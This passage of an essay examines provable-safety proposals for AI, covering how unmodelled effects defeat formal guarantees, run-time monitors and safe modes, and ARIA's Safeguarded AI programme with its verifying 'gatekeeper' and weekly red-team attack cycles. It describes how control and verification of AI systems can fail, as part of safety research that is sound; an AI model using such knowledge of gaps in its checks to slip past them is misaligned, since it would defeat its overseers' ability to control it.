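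A reader commenting on the essay objects that Dickson criticises other researchers' more extreme claims and then assumes that Dalrymple and colleagues make them too. The reader points to their narrower examples, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. The objection is partly right. Proving that a machine will not make any sequence on a fixed list requires a model of the machine, which is far smaller than a model of the human body. Dickson also describes the hoped-for guarantees as failure rates of zero, while the guarantees in the paper can be upper bounds on the probability of failure. But the paper also proposes an agent that would verify whether a sequence's risk of harmful applications stays below a bound. That requires a model of how molecular structure relates to disease, where unknown effects are likely, so Dickson's scepticism seems justified in that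 case.

Some of the disagreement is about emphasis. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, supports formal verification as part of a portfolio of methods but thinks many papers substantially overstate what it can do. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend a portfolio.

### What the defenders' replies do for an omitted effect

Defenders reply that a guarantee can be useful without a fully accurate model, and give cryptography as an example. A typical security proof covers every attacker with limited computing power, including those who use methods nobody has invented yet, provided that some mathematical problem is as hard as people believe. This is a strong example of overapproximation. But such a proof usually assumes that the attacker sees only certain information, such as the encrypted messages. If a chip's power consumption reveals the key, that assumption is false,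 and the proof doesn't apply. Cryptography therefore shows how to allow for unknown behaviour through known channels, but not how to allow for unknown channels, such as the wire from the cabinet's door to its fan.

Aircraft controllers are the other common example. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, engineers can write adequate models by hand for these controllers because they know or can control the operating environment. A flight model may allow for gusts up to a certain strength, and the proof covers any disturbance within that limit, even one whose cause nobody thought of. The interlock doesn't stay within a limit, because it stops the fan completely. The lesson from aviation is to change the cabinet's equipment until the claim is true, for instance by giving the fan a power supply that the door can't interrupt.

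The most useful response to an omitted effect is to watch for signs of model error at run time and switch to a safe mode if they appear. Like the cabinet's monitor, this can catch an effect that nobody suspected, provided that a sensor detects it in time and the safe mode still works. Dalrymple and colleagues recognise that shutting down can be dangerous, for example when the system is controlling a moving car. For self-driving cars, they suggest a backup system with a smaller core specification and a world model that makes weaker assumptions. They also suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it must be verified again or move to a safe mode. This shortens the time a proof has to cover, but verifying the system again with the same model would still miss the interlock.

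### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple also led the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which attempted to put the proposal into practice. Its original aim, published in early 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verifying "gatekeeper". *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, April 2025) announced that nine teams would develop methods for such guarantees.

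The programme has since changed direction twice. ARIA first cancelled its planned work on specialised machine learning. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, so he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities without ARIA's help. ARIA moved the £18 million for that work into tools for modelling and proof. According to the programme page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it then dropped a planned funding round for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical processes, and turned to cybersecurity. Dalrymple became technical adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director.

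In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. She calls for a modelling language that can represent both ordinary probabilities and Knightian uncertainty, so it could express every row of the table above. Once AI makes proofs easy to produce, she writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". She therefore wants tools that help people find hidden assumptions, and monitors that compare observations with the model. She also acknowledges Dickson's problem of matching a proof to a machine, and writes that outsiders need good reason to trust that "the proof actually pertains to the system in question". These are research goals, and the programme is due to end in 2027.

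The programme's move to cybersecurity makes no-change claims easier to check, because tools can analyse a program's code. ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), makes the stronger claim that attacks made purely by sending data to a system have a bounded range of targets, which people could in principle describe completely. The claim excludes social engineering, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels (such as a chip's power consumption).

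A proof about source code assumes that the compiler and the processor behave as described. It also assumes that writing to one part of memory leaves the rest unchanged, which the RowHammer experiments showed to be false for many chips. ARIA wants to extend proofs down through compiled programs to the hardware. That would replace some assumptions about the lower layers with proofs, but the lowest layer would still need evidence from physical tests.

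The call requires proofs of security "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". It also notes that a specification may be incomplete and that a threat model may omit real attacks. ARIA therefore planned to pay an independent team to attack every system. Each eight-week cycle would have six weeks for building and verification, one week for attacks, and a final week for review. The attackers can find an omitted effect that the verifier cannot detect, but a week without a successful attack is weak evidence that no effect was omitted.

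ARIA has now funded eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Its programme page doesn't yet present a finished demonstration with a list of its modelling assumptions, but the call set 1 September 2026 as the earliest start date. ARIA is also letting its earlier cyber-physical projects run to completion. One of them has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those supply chains. A certificate that a delivery plan is safe, based on such a model, could depend on claims like "rerouting this lorry doesn't change the temperature of its cargo", and a published demonstration would need to list them.
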